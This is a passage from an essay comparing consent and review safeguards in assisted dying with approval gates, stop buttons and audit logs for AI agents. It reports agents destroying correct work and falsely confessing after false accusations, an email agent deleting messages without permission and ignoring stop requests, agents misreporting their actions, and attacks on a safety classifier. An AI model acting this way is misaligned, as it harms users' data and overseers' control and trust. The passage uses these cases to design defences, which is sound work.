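The agent could search the transcripts for the supplier's name, keep the 130 recordings it finds and delete the rest. But this relies on the agent's guess about what the lawyer meant. It could delete recordings the lawyer wanted kept, because a customer complaining about a broken kettle may never mention who made it.

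A better procedure has five steps:

1. **Pause the whole deletion.** At 50 megabytes each, the recordings take up 200 gigabytes. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them for another week costs roughly $1. Destroying evidence could cost the shop the case.
2. **Find the person who can answer.** This is the lawyer. The operations manager wrote the deletion rule, but she has no authority to end a legal hold.
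3. **Ask one question that shows the conflict.** The agent quotes both instructions, gives the number of recordings and asks whether the hold covers customer calls and how to identify them.
4. **Apply the answer.** The lawyer wants every call about an order that included a Brandt product. Matching order numbers finds 410 recordings, including the original 130. The agent keeps these and deletes the other 3,590. The compromise would have destroyed 280 recordings that she needed.
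5. **Correct the standing instruction.** The manager adds an exception for those orders that lasts until the lawyer lifts it, and the software enforces it. The agent doesn't have to ask again on 1 November.

The answer might be harder if the shop had promised customers that it would delete their calls after 12 months. Keeping the recordings would then burden people who hadn't agreed to it, as well as costing $1 for storage. The agent could lock the recordings so that nobody can listen to them, and leave the lawyer to decide which ones the law requires the shop to keep.

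## Confirming at the moment of action

The shop's permission to delete the recordings was right in March, but by October its lawyer needed them. The shop still had them because the agent asked on the day it was due to delete them. Consent to an assisted death can also go out of date. A patient's pain may ease after the doctors have finished their assessments, or she may find, with the syringe in the room, that she doesn't want to go through with it.

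Earlier checks can't catch later changes, so the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) requires a final check. Immediately before the procedure, the clinician must give the person an opportunity to withdraw her request and must obtain her express consent.

### Who makes the last move

In Oregon nobody has to ask the patient to confirm her decision, because she confirms it by taking the drug herself. She can keep the drug for as long as she likes, and one person who died in 2025 had made a first request almost seven years earlier. When a clinician gives an injection, the patient only has to lie still, so an express "yes" distinguishes consent from silence.

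Taking the drug oneself is strong evidence of wanting to take it, but there may be no independent witness. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary* (2026), no health care provider or volunteer was present when 65 of the 400 patients took the drug, and the agency doesn't know who was there for another 90. If a relative was pressing one of those 65 patients, no provider or volunteer was there to notice. The chance to change one's mind also ends quickly. Where the time is known, patients lost consciousness a median of five minutes after taking the drug.

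### What late checks reveal

In Canada, 68 people withdrew their requests for an assisted death immediately before the procedure in 2024, according to Health Canada. That is about a tenth of all withdrawals. Among patients who still had the capacity to answer, roughly one in 230 said no at the last moment.

The count is a little uncertain because Health Canada's percentages for the two tracks account for only about 57 of the 68 people. The other 11 or so apparently had no track on record, which is odd for people whose procedure was about to begin. Some practitioners may therefore have interpreted "immediately before" loosely.

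Health Canada's *Fifth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada, 2023* lists 36 last-minute withdrawals for 2023, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 2024 count. It includes only requests that people both made and withdrew in 2023, whereas the 2024 count includes withdrawals of older requests. Health Canada has since revised total withdrawals in 2023 from 496 to 574. If last-minute withdrawals rose in proportion, there were about 42 that year, so some of the increase in 2024 may be real.

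Counting all 68 as prevented deaths would overstate the question's effect, because some of these people would have spoken up without it and some may have chosen a later date. The question can also miss people who have doubts. A patient whose children have flown in to say goodbye may say yes because she finds it hard to disappoint them, and her answer looks like any other in the records. But preventing even a few deaths would easily justify the few seconds it takes to ask.

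Oregon's closest equivalent is the unused prescription. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, 358 died from taking the drug and 100 died of other causes without taking it. Another 80 had died, but the agency didn't yet know whether they had taken the drug, and it didn't know whether the remaining 99 were alive. So between 19% and 33% of the 538 people known to have died never took it.

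Patients may leave the drug unused without having changed their minds. Some may die or lose the ability to swallow before they planned to take it. Others may have wanted it only in case their pain became unbearable, and it never did. Oregon's summary doesn't include reasons, so we can't tell from it how many of the 100 decided against an assisted death. The unused prescriptions therefore can't show that Oregonians change their minds more often than Canadians do.

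### Canada's waiver of final consent

Requiring final consent can harm a patient who still wants an assisted death but can no longer answer. Audrey Parker, a 57-year-old woman from Nova Scotia with breast cancer, drew public attention to the fact that some people were choosing to die earlier than they wanted because they feared losing the capacity to consent. In March 2021 Parliament created an exception to the requirement, known as "Audrey's Amendment", according to CAMAP's *Guidance on the Use of a Waiver of Final Consent* (2024).

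The exception lets a clinician proceed without final consent if all of these conditions hold:

- The person's natural death is reasonably foreseeable.
- She met all the eligibility criteria and the other safeguards before she lost capacity.
- The clinician had warned her that she might lose capacity.
- They had agreed in writing on a specific day, and she had consented to die on or before it if she lost capacity first.
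- She has now lost capacity.
- She doesn't refuse or resist through words, sounds or gestures.

Most clinicians wait until a patient has fully qualified before agreeing to a waiver. The law allows an earlier agreement, but the clinician can't use it unless the patient qualifies before losing capacity.

Federal law sets no maximum time between the agreement and the chosen day, though Quebec allows only 90 days. The waiver lapses once the day has passed, and a new date requires a new agreement. If the patient can still decide on the day, the clinician has to ask for her consent even if she signed a waiver. The waiver doesn't oblige the clinician to act, and CAMAP suggests describing it to families as "like a permission slip, not a binding contract".

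Any refusal or resistance cancels the waiver, but the law excludes involuntary reactions to contact, such as flinching from a needle. Health Canada's guidance treats the cancellation as permanent, so the patient would have to regain capacity and then either consent or sign a new waiver. CAMAP points out that a delirious patient might say she doesn't want the medication, then recover the next day and want the original waiver to stand. It still advises clinicians to follow the guidance, because no court has ruled on the question.

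In the Netherlands, by contrast, the courts cleared the doctor in the 2016 dementia case even though the patient had drawn back from the drip and tried to sit up during the injection.

The Canadian rule is clearer, but the clinician who came to carry out the procedure still has to tell a refusal from a reflex. Sedation can also remove the evidence of a refusal, since a deeply sedated patient has no way to object. CAMAP accepts sedation when a patient asks for it, for example because she is afraid or doesn't want her family to mistake a twitch for a refusal. If she seems to have doubts, CAMAP advises against sedating her and then relying on a waiver.

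Clinicians used a waiver in 785 assisted deaths in 2024, or 4.8% of the total. Cancer was an underlying condition in 79% of these cases, so the waiver is not used mainly by people with dementia. The count of 785 leaves out people who signed a waiver but kept their capacity and consented in the usual way. It also leaves out anyone whose resistance stopped the procedure, so it can't show how often the rule on refusal protects someone.

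### When an agent gives in to a false accusation

A late objection stops an irreversible act in assisted dying, but it can cause one when the objection is to an AI agent's work. If someone tells the agent that its finished work is faulty, the agent may destroy good work in trying to fix it.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested this with 365 tasks. Each agent began with correct work that it had either just completed or taken over with supporting records. It was then falsely told that the work had caused a problem. The facts that would have settled the matter were in an outside system the agent couldn't reach, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

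In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. There is no replacement, so removing the certificate would take the secure site offline. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models left it in place and asked the provider to check.

The experiment had two main measures. The over-correction rate is the share of runs in which the agent damaged the correct work. To detect damage, Mao and colleagues replayed a fixed set of events after each run, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website. All had worked before the accusation, so a run counted as damaged if any now failed. The false confession rate is the share of runs in which the agent at least partly accepted the blame. An AI model judged this from the full record of the run, and its labels matched human experts' labels in 85% of the runs the experts checked. An agent can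 accept blame without damaging the work, for example by apologizing but changing nothing, and it can damage the work without accepting blame.

The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7%, and in most of those runs it had cited the evidence for keeping the work before changing it. Telling an agent to review the evidence is therefore not enough.

Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs.

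| Safeguard | Runs with damaged work | Runs with a false confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| A written rule to find new evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| A gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| The same gate, active only when the recent record shows warning signs | 10.8% | 18.5% |

The gate on irreversible actions blocked destructive tool calls until either the agent cited new, independently checkable evidence in its workspace or a user confirmed the action a second time.

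This gate prevented most of the damage but left many false confessions. It controls the agent's tool use but not what the agent writes. An agent that leaves the certificate alone can still report that the certificate caused the error, and a colleague who believes the report may remove the certificate herself. The written rule reduced false confessions more and prevented almost as much damage. A builder can use both, since the rule is easy to add and the gate still works if the agent ignores the rule.

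If the manager who wrongly blamed the certificate also confirms its removal, she will probably repeat her mistake, so the confirmation gate should first show her why the certificate is there and what will stop working without it. The gate should also accept confirmation only through a channel that the agent can't write to. When the accusation was in the project's own files, agents accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs, so an attacker who can edit a file shouldn't also be able to supply the approval.

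Every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how often the safeguards would block a necessary repair. Anyone considering such a gate should also test it on justified complaints.

### Stopping an agent that has already started

A written rule also fails if the agent loses it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026), but on the real inbox it started deleting messages without permission.

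Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working. She told it several times to stop but couldn't stop it from her phone, and it carried on until she reached the computer it was running on and shut it down (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026)).

Accounts of the damage differ, though all rely on what Yue reported. TechBriefly puts the number of deleted emails at more than 200, Goldman describes the loss of the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails. In all three accounts, the agent acted without the approval Yue had required.

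A message telling an agent to stop is text that the model has to process, so it works only if the model receives it in time and follows it. A reliable stop has to bypass the model and cut off its access to the tools. For an email agent, that could be a button on the owner's phone that withdraws the agent's permission to change the mailbox. The button also has to cancel any queued deletions and stop any other agents that the email agent has started.

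An agent's speed also affects how much damage it does before someone stops it. If an agent deletes five emails a second and its owner needs 90 seconds to notice and press the button, she loses 450 emails. Mail software that allowed only ten deletions a minute would reduce the loss to 15.

Stopping an agent should cancel its earlier approvals, just as a patient's refusal cancels a waiver of final consent in Canada. Otherwise the agent might restart, find an old approval and carry on. This strict rule can be hard on a delirious patient, who may be unable to consent again, but an agent's owner can renew the approval.

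Some actions, like changing a flight booking, are dangerous to leave unfinished. Under Canadian law, a patient who plans to take the drug herself can agree in writing that a clinician will be present and will give a second drug if she loses capacity but doesn't die within a set time. The principal and the builder should likewise decide in advance what happens if the agent is stopped partway through a task. If it has moved half of a database, for example, the default should be to keep both copies and wait for a person.

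The owner should test the stop button under realistic conditions. Weeks of good behaviour on a small test inbox showed little about what would happen on a larger one, where the agent had much more to read. She could have the agent label thousands of real emails, which is easy to undo, and press the button partway through.

As with the Replit code freeze, a limit enforced in software would have been better still, because it would have held even after the agent lost Yue's instruction.

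### A procedure for the final check

Suppose a principal approves the permanent deletion of a folder of 1,240 old product photos on Monday, and the agent is ready to delete it on Thursday. The final check has four steps:

1. **Re-read the current state.** The gate's software inspects the folder itself and doesn't rely on the agent's notes. It finds 1,243 photos, because a colleague added three on Wednesday. Monday's approval doesn't cover those.
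2. **Show the exact target and effect.** "Continue with the clean-up?" tells the principal almost nothing. The request should give the folder's name and the number of photos, point out the three new ones, and state that nobody can recover them because there is no backup.
3. **Accept any refusal.** "No", "wait" and "not today" all end the attempt. The agent can ask what she would like it to do instead, but it can't keep rewording the request until she agrees. A clinician has to consider whether a movement was a reflex, because stopping by mistake could deny a patient the death she wanted. Here a mistaken stop only means keeping some photos a little longer.
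4. **Treat silence as no.** If she hasn't answered by the end of the day, the request expires and the photos stay. The agent has to start again from the first step if it asks later.

If she says yes, the software deletes only the photos on the list she saw. If any of them has changed since she saw it, the software stops and asks again. Without this final check, a colleague could replace a photo in the minute between her answer and the deletion, and the agent would delete the new one without her consent.

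The fourth step is stricter than the rule for scheduled key deletions because a key's owner has already ordered the deletion, while the agent still needs a new decision from its principal. The principal's silence may only mean that she is on a plane.

To avoid approval fatigue, the gate should keep this check for the few irreversible actions that need a person's decision.

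## Reporting and reviewing after the act

All the safeguards described so far operate while someone can still stop the process. Dutch law adds one that begins after the patient has died. The doctor reports what she did, and a committee decides whether she met the due care criteria. This review can't help that patient, so its value depends on what it changes for later patients.

### From the doctor's report to a finding

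A Dutch doctor may not certify a death by euthanasia as natural. She notifies the municipal pathologist, who forwards the file to one of five regional committees. The file contains her own report, the consultant's report, parts of the medical record, any written directive and a statement from the pathologist. Failing to report is an offence even if she met every other requirement, according to *The legal relevance of a minor patient's wish to die*.

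The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie describe what happens next:

1. A secretary, who is a lawyer, reads the file and provisionally sorts it. In 2025 the secretaries marked 95.3% of reports as raising no questions.
2. A lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor assess those files online. If any of them has doubts, the case can go to a meeting, which happened 65 times in 2025.
3. The committee discusses the other files in person. Cases involving psychiatric illness, advanced dementia or a minor always go to a meeting, whether or not anything looks wrong.
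4. If something is unclear, the committee questions the doctor or the consultant. In 2025 it asked for a written explanation in 18 cases and held an interview in 23.
5. Before an adverse finding, the committee must offer the doctor an interview. It also posts its draft in an online forum where members of all five committees can comment.

The committee has six weeks, which it can extend by another six. In 2025 the average was 37 days.

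The committees were clearing a backlog that year and judged roughly 11,250 cases, over 900 more than they received. With three readers per case and 54 members, that averages about 625 files per member, or 12 a week.

If the committee finds that the doctor met the criteria, the case ends. Otherwise it goes to the Public Prosecution Service and the health inspectorate, which rarely take it much further. The fourth official evaluation of the law, *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* (Van der Heide, Legemaate, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues, 2023), counted 44 adverse findings among 42,396 reports from 2017 to 2022. The inspectorate brought one disciplinary complaint, which ended in a warning. Prosecutors took none of the 44 cases to court, but closed nine conditionally, with a formal response to the doctor. The prosecution over the 2016 dementia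 case arose from an earlier finding.

One reason may be that prosecutors can bring only a very serious charge. In principle, a doctor who picks the wrong consultant is liable for the same crime as one who never established that the patient was suffering. Van der Heide and colleagues recommend making a breach of the criteria a separate offence.

### What the doctors got wrong

| Year | Reports received | Adverse findings | Share |
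|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,720 | 13 | 0.15% |
| 2023 | 9,068 | 5 | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 9,958 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 2025 | 10,341 | 7 | 0.07% |

*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, 2025) gives the 2024 figures. The health minister confirmed the 2025 figures in a letter to parliament (Hermans, 2026, in *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025*).

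The numbers are so small that administrative delays can noticeably change the yearly totals. The committees held up several cases in 2023 while they settled an internal disagreement, and two adverse findings were not issued until January 2024. Without the delay, there would have been seven adverse findings in 2023 and four in 2024.

Five of the seven findings in 2025 concerned how the doctor carried out the procedure. Normally the doctor injects a drug that puts the patient into a coma, checks that she is deeply unconscious, and then injects a muscle relaxant that stops her breathing. If the needle has slipped out of the vein, the first drug spreads slowly under the skin, and the coma may be shallow and short. The patient could then wake up paralysed and feel herself suffocating, unable to tell anyone. Under the medical guideline, the doctor should therefore start again with a new needle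 and full doses of both drugs.

Three doctors didn't do this. One put in a new needle but skipped the second dose of the coma drug, because he feared it would make the small needle fail again. Another gave that dose through the line that had already failed, and the procedure took 65 minutes. The third waited for the drug to work from under the skin, then gave the relaxant about ten minutes after his last proper check. The committees couldn't rule out that these three patients had felt the relaxant working.

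In the other two cases, the doctor responsible hadn't given the drugs himself. One involved a couple who wanted to die at the same moment. Their doctor injected the husband while a trainee injected the wife. The trainee had never met the wife before the doctor asked for help.

The remaining two findings from 2025 concerned outside opinions. In one case, a doctor sat beside a woman with dementia throughout the consultant's visit. He kept quiet, but she looked at him several times when the consultant asked her a question. In the other, a psychiatrist who was going to perform euthanasia knew the psychiatrist giving the second opinion both privately and professionally. She had no contact with him about the patient and received his conclusion through the patient's therapist. The committee accepted that he had judged independently, but found that without talking to him she couldn't properly test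 her own conviction.

Psychiatric cases were more prominent in 2023. In three of that year's five findings, the doctor had failed to obtain an adequate opinion from an independent psychiatrist. According to RTE, one of these doctors told the committee that such advice hardly ever leads to new insights. In another case, the consultant was a patient at the doctor's own practice. The doctor and the consultant had both noticed this and decided it didn't matter, because neither knew what the code said about it.

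Most of these look like mistakes by doctors who meant well, partly because the committees that find them rely heavily on what doctors write down and admit. For example, the doctor of the couple who died together stated in his report that the trainee had given the injection.

### What a rate below 0.1% can show

The committees almost never fault a doctor whose file they have read, but that rate doesn't measure how often doctors depart from the rules. In 2025 the committees noticed several consultations that took place in front of the doctor, but only one led to an adverse finding. They also noticed that consultants regularly failed to speak to the patient alone, and raised the matter with SCEN, the consultants' network.

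A good file also helps the doctor. According to Van der Heide and colleagues, a doctor who departs from the code gets some leeway if she explains why and has decided with extra care, and the committees give great weight to the care shown in her reporting. This is reasonable because careful doctors usually write careful reports, but a careless doctor who writes well may also benefit.

Coercion is the larger problem. If neither the doctor nor the consultant notices it, the file looks ordinary. The patient is dead and can't contradict their reports, and the committees' published procedure includes no step for hearing the family. Such a review can detect a missing consultant or a delay between two injections far more easily than it can detect that a patient was frightened.

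This doesn't show that the true rate of serious error is high. As with a panel that rarely refuses, a blind rereading of approved files would reveal more than the rate of findings does. Here, researchers could also interview the relatives. The yearly totals are little help because, even if the underlying rate stayed constant at seven findings a year, chance alone would usually produce between about three and 12.

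### Cases that no committee sees

To count euthanasia deaths that nobody reported, researchers start from death certificates, because the case files cover only reported deaths. They draw a random sample of all deaths and ask the doctors what they did, which drugs they used and what they intended. The researchers then decide from the answers whether each death was euthanasia, whatever the doctor called it.

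*Is educational attainment related to end-of-life decision-making?* describes a survey of doctors about deaths in 2007 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The researchers sampled 6,927 deaths, taking more from causes of death where a medical decision was likely to have played a part. A lawyer handled the mailing so that nobody could link an answer to a doctor or a patient. The response rate for eligible deaths was about 58%. The researchers estimated 1,040 cases of euthanasia that year, of which doctors had reported 549.

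| Place and year | Share of cases reported |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2001 | Just over half |
| Flanders, 2007 | 53% |
| Netherlands, 2015 | 81% |
| Netherlands, 2021 | 83% |

The 2001 Dutch figure comes from *Physician-assisted suicide*, and the 2015 figure from *Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide in Patients With Multiple Geriatric Syndromes*. The Flemish figure of 52% is old, but *Efficacy and safety of drugs used for ‘assisted dying’* still gives it as if it described Belgium today.

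Statistics Netherlands and two university hospitals conducted the 2021 Dutch survey together (Statistics Netherlands' *End-of-life care often involves pain or symptom management*). Van der Heide and colleagues used it to estimate that there were 9,025 cases of euthanasia and 250 of assisted suicide. Doctors reported 7,666 cases that year, so about 1,600 never reached a committee. By comparison, the committees made 44 adverse findings in six years.

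Doctors' reasons for not reporting seem to have changed. In an older Dutch study, 92% of general practitioners with unreported cases wanted to avoid the bother of a judicial inquiry, and 79% of nursing-home doctors thought the law had no place in such decisions. In the recent evaluation, two-thirds of doctors were neutral about reporting and review, one in five found it time-consuming or burdensome, and none felt treated as a suspect. Doctors who avoid reporting may also avoid surveys about it.

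Today most unreported cases are ones that the doctor doesn't regard as ending a life. For example, a dying patient asks for euthanasia, and the doctor gives her a large dose of morphine, intending to hasten her death but thinking of it as pain relief. The Flemish survey found the same pattern, with doctors reporting 67 of the 72 cases (93%) that they regarded as euthanasia.

So most of the 1,600 were probably not secret versions of the usual procedure with a coma drug and a muscle relaxant. They still matter, because a doctor who doesn't think she is performing euthanasia has no reason to call a consultant. A stiffer penalty for not reporting would do little about them, since she doesn't think she has anything to report. Van der Heide and colleagues recommend a clearer legal boundary and better training.

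The death certificate is also an unreliable safeguard. *Completing Death Certificates in Hospital Setting* examined 517 Dutch certificates and found 16 deaths that hospital doctors had wrongly certified as natural. The abstract doesn't mention euthanasia, but a doctor who certified an assisted death as natural would keep it from the committees.

### A reviewer with a case of his own

Belgium has a single federal commission with 16 members. *Improving control over euthanasia of persons with psychiatric illness* describes how the members first read an anonymous part of each report and learn who the doctor and patient were only if a majority votes to open the other part. They opened it in 21.8% of the 24,522 cases reported up to 2020, usually to ask the doctor for more information.

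In April 2012 a Belgian woman who had suffered from depression for about 40 years died by euthanasia. Her son, Tom Mortier, learned of it the next day. The doctor who had ended her life also co-chaired the federal commission that later reviewed and approved the case. The procedure did not require him to withdraw. According to the government, a member who recognized his own case would stay silent.

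In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that leaving this to the member's discretion did not make the review independent. It also found that the criminal investigation following the son's complaint had taken too long. For both reasons, the court held that Belgium had violated its duty to examine the death properly, which is part of the right to life.

The court did not object to reviewing euthanasia only afterwards, as long as the law contains adequate safeguards before the act. It found that Belgium's law did, and that the evidence didn't show that the woman's euthanasia had breached them. It also rejected her son's claim that the state had violated his right to family life. The doctors had urged his mother several times to contact her children, and they had to respect her wishes and confidentiality.

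Belgium had presumably made the reports anonymous to keep the review impartial, but here anonymity hid a conflict of interest. It would be better for someone outside the commission to check the names and remove any member connected to the case before the others read it.

### Ontario and Oregon

In Ontario, the coroner's office reviews assisted deaths. In 2024 Alexander Raikin, a critic of Canada's law, reported in *The New Atlantis*, citing leaked documents, that the office had recorded 428 cases of possible criminal violations and referred none to the police. The office's responses escalate from an informal conversation or an educational email to referral to the practitioner's regulator and the police.

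Critics regard the lack of police referrals as a failure to enforce the law. The total number of possible violations isn't enough to judge whether they are right, because it can include both missed notifications and ineligible patients, and an email is a sensible response only to a missed notification. The public would need to see the cases sorted by seriousness, with the response to each. A reviewer who records every departure from the rules can report far more of them than the Dutch committees do, so the total doesn't necessarily mean that doctors in Ontario are less careful than Dutch doctors.

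The Oregon Health Authority made no referrals to the state medical board over reporting failures in 2025. The agency doesn't investigate whether patients met the criteria, so the lack of referrals is some evidence that doctors completed the paperwork but very little evidence that patients were eligible. Under-reporting seems rare in Oregon. *Physician-assisted suicide* cites an older survey of dying Oregonians that found no unreported cases.

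Elsewhere, outsiders often have even less information. *Assisted death in eating disorders* cites a study of 27 jurisdictions with legal assisted dying, only 16 of which regularly published reports.

### Does review after the act work?

Supporters of the Dutch system say it teaches doctors and keeps them reporting. The government set up the committees in 1998 partly to put some distance between doctors and the criminal law, so that more doctors would report. Reporting rose from just over half of cases in 2001 to about four in five by 2015. The 2002 law probably helped, because under it a favourable finding ended the case, but medical habits and the choice of drugs were also changing in the same period.

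Better evidence that the committees teach doctors comes from their handling of failed injections. In 2023 they realized they were judging these cases inconsistently. They put the cases on hold, studied the risk of patients waking up, and announced a rule in their report for 2024. Since July 2025 they have faulted any doctor who lets 30 minutes or more pass between the coma drug and the last dose of muscle relaxant, unless the doctor has given a new dose of the coma drug through a working line. Under the medical guideline, which changed at the end of 2025, doctors should now start again if the patient isn't deeply unconscious ten minutes after the coma drug, or is still breathing ten minutes after the relaxant.

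Doctors who rarely provide assisted dying now have a clear instruction for a frightening moment because earlier doctors honestly described what had gone wrong. But the rule took about two years to introduce and came too late to help the patients whose cases prompted it.

Critics object that no finding can bring a patient back, and that the evidence comes from the person under review. Both points are correct, but harsher punishment might not help. For example, if a tougher policy doubled the adverse findings from seven to 14 a year but lowered the reporting rate from 83% to 80%, about 280 more deaths would go unreported each year. Nobody knows whether doctors would react this strongly, but the old surveys suggest that fear of an inquiry once kept many of them from reporting.

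Review after the act seems useful for improving technique but poor for detecting pressure on a patient or a bad judgment about her suffering. Those problems need checks while she can still speak, such as a private conversation with the consultant.

### Records that an agent can't change

A doctor has to report herself because she may be the only person who knows what happened. With an AI agent, the gate can record every tool call. This removes the main weakness of the Dutch system, its reliance on self-reporting, provided that the agent can't edit the record. An agent's own summary can't replace this record, because agents sometimes tell users that they held back from an action they had carried out.

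For each irreversible action, the record should contain:

- the exact command and its target, in the form the tool received it
- the principal's own words, and who approved the action
- what the gate checked and what it found
- the state of the data before and after.

The log can also include the agent's explanation, clearly marked as the agent's. The software should keep the log in storage where the agent can add entries only through the gate and can't delete any. It can also attach to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. An intruder with full control could recalculate all the codes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system.

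If the record includes only actions that someone has labelled irreversible, it will omit irreversible actions with other labels, just as the committees miss morphine deaths that doctors call pain relief. For example, an agent may describe deleting a customer's files as "cleaning up", and the maker of the tool it used may have marked that tool as harmless.

A company can test for this with its own version of the death-certificate survey. Suppose its database logged 400 deletions by the agent's account last month, but the gate recorded only 380. The other 20 bypassed the gate, so its record covers 95% of deletions. Unlike the Dutch researchers, who can only estimate how many cases are missing, the company can look up all 20 deletions and find out how they bypassed the gate.

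### Choosing which actions to review

The Dutch committees can read every file because they receive about 10,000 a year. A company whose agents take 800 irreversible actions a month could have software check each one for a valid approval, but people could properly review only some of them.

The company should choose some of the agent's actions at random to review. If 1% of actions are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. So if a careful reviewer finds no faults in 300, the fault rate is probably below 1%. The company should also review every action that looks suspicious, but keep those results separate from the random sample, because they can't be used to estimate how common faults are.

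In Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to approve actions. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

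The two percentages count harm rated 7 or above, but the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each setting had or how many of them its systems flagged. This invented example shows how much that could matter:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
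| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

Here the two settings are equally safe, and the whole gap comes from the safety systems flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode. That could happen if, for example, actions the classifier had blocked still triggered flags. The bias could also be in the opposite direction and hide part of auto mode's advantage.

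The experiment in which testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is therefore much stronger evidence for the classifier. To compare the settings in real use, Anthropic could randomly assign new users a default setting for a few weeks and grade a random sample of all their sessions, whether or not they were flagged.

### Duties to report incidents

Some laws already require reports when an AI system causes serious harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

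These duties fall on model developers, and lawmakers wrote them with disasters in mind. A shop whose agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a year of orders will usually have nothing to report under either law. An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers more everyday cases. It counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The organization responsible must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This rule would normally apply if an EU clinic's agent wrongly deleted patient records, just as it would if an employee had deleted them.

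No legal definition of an incident will cover everything worth learning from, so a company should also collect its near misses. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both before they did any damage, but each revealed a kind of mistake that it could miss next time.

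### Correcting every copy

When a Dutch committee faults a doctor, that doctor learns from it directly, but other doctors have to read about it. Relying on them to read is unreliable, as shown by the doctor who used his own patient as a consultant although the code of practice already covered this. An AI developer, by contrast, can change the behaviour of every copy within days by correcting the model or a gate.

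Someone has to make that correction, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder won't necessarily be more careful the next time. Its developer may retrain the model, but a company that only uses the agent can still tighten its permissions or add a check before it acts.

A correction can also introduce new mistakes everywhere at once. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier and shared some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This was clearly an improvement, but Anthropic knew about the new misses only because Apollo had kept some attacks back. A company that changes its gate after an incident should rerun old cases that the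 gate handled correctly, as well as the one that went wrong.

Review can't deter an agent as it might deter a doctor, who could lose a licence or, in principle, go to prison. An agent has no money or career to lose, but the people around it do, so the record should name whoever granted the permission, approved the action or switched off a check. A company that wants honest reports from these people should treat hiding an incident more severely than reporting one, as the Dutch do. If an engineer admits within the hour that she gave an agent too much access, her colleagues may still have time to restore the data.

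## A complete gate worked through with numbers

In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that an AI agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) reports that he blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, and that many people online blamed him. Nine seconds is too short for anyone to step in, so the checks have to come before the deletion.

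A hypothetical company uses an agent to maintain its cloud systems. The agent adds storage, restarts servers, changes access rights and deletes unused resources, making 100,000 tool calls a month. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible holds here, the agent makes 800 irreversible calls a month. If 1% of those are wrong, meaning that the person entitled to decide would have refused if she had understood the action, the agent makes eight wrong irreversible calls a month, or 96 a year. Both percentages could be far off, since the 0.8% covers agents of every kind and the 1% is invented.

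### Before asking for approval

The gate runs in a proxy, a program between the agent and the cloud systems. The proxy holds the passwords, so the agent can't bypass it. Google uses proxies like this to require a second person's approval, log every request and apply changes such as restarts gradually.

**Step 1: make actions reversible.** The engineers add a trash area and automatic copies, and keep backups in an account the agent can't reach. They also ban a few commands outright. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, ban recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. If half of the irreversible actions become reversible, including half of the wrong ones, 400 irreversible actions a month remain, four of them wrong. Many of these, such as emailing customers or making a private folder public, will affect outsiders.

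**Step 2: test the request.** Software checks that each action traces back to someone with the authority to order it, has a specified target and falls within a current permission. Assume that each month the check stops one of the four wrong actions and sends back 20 good ones with a question. That leaves three wrong actions a month, or 36 a year.

### Choosing the second assessor

**Step 3** is the second assessor. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, including the observed overlap between people and the classifier. The last column adds a one-day delay, which I assume stops 40% of the remaining errors.

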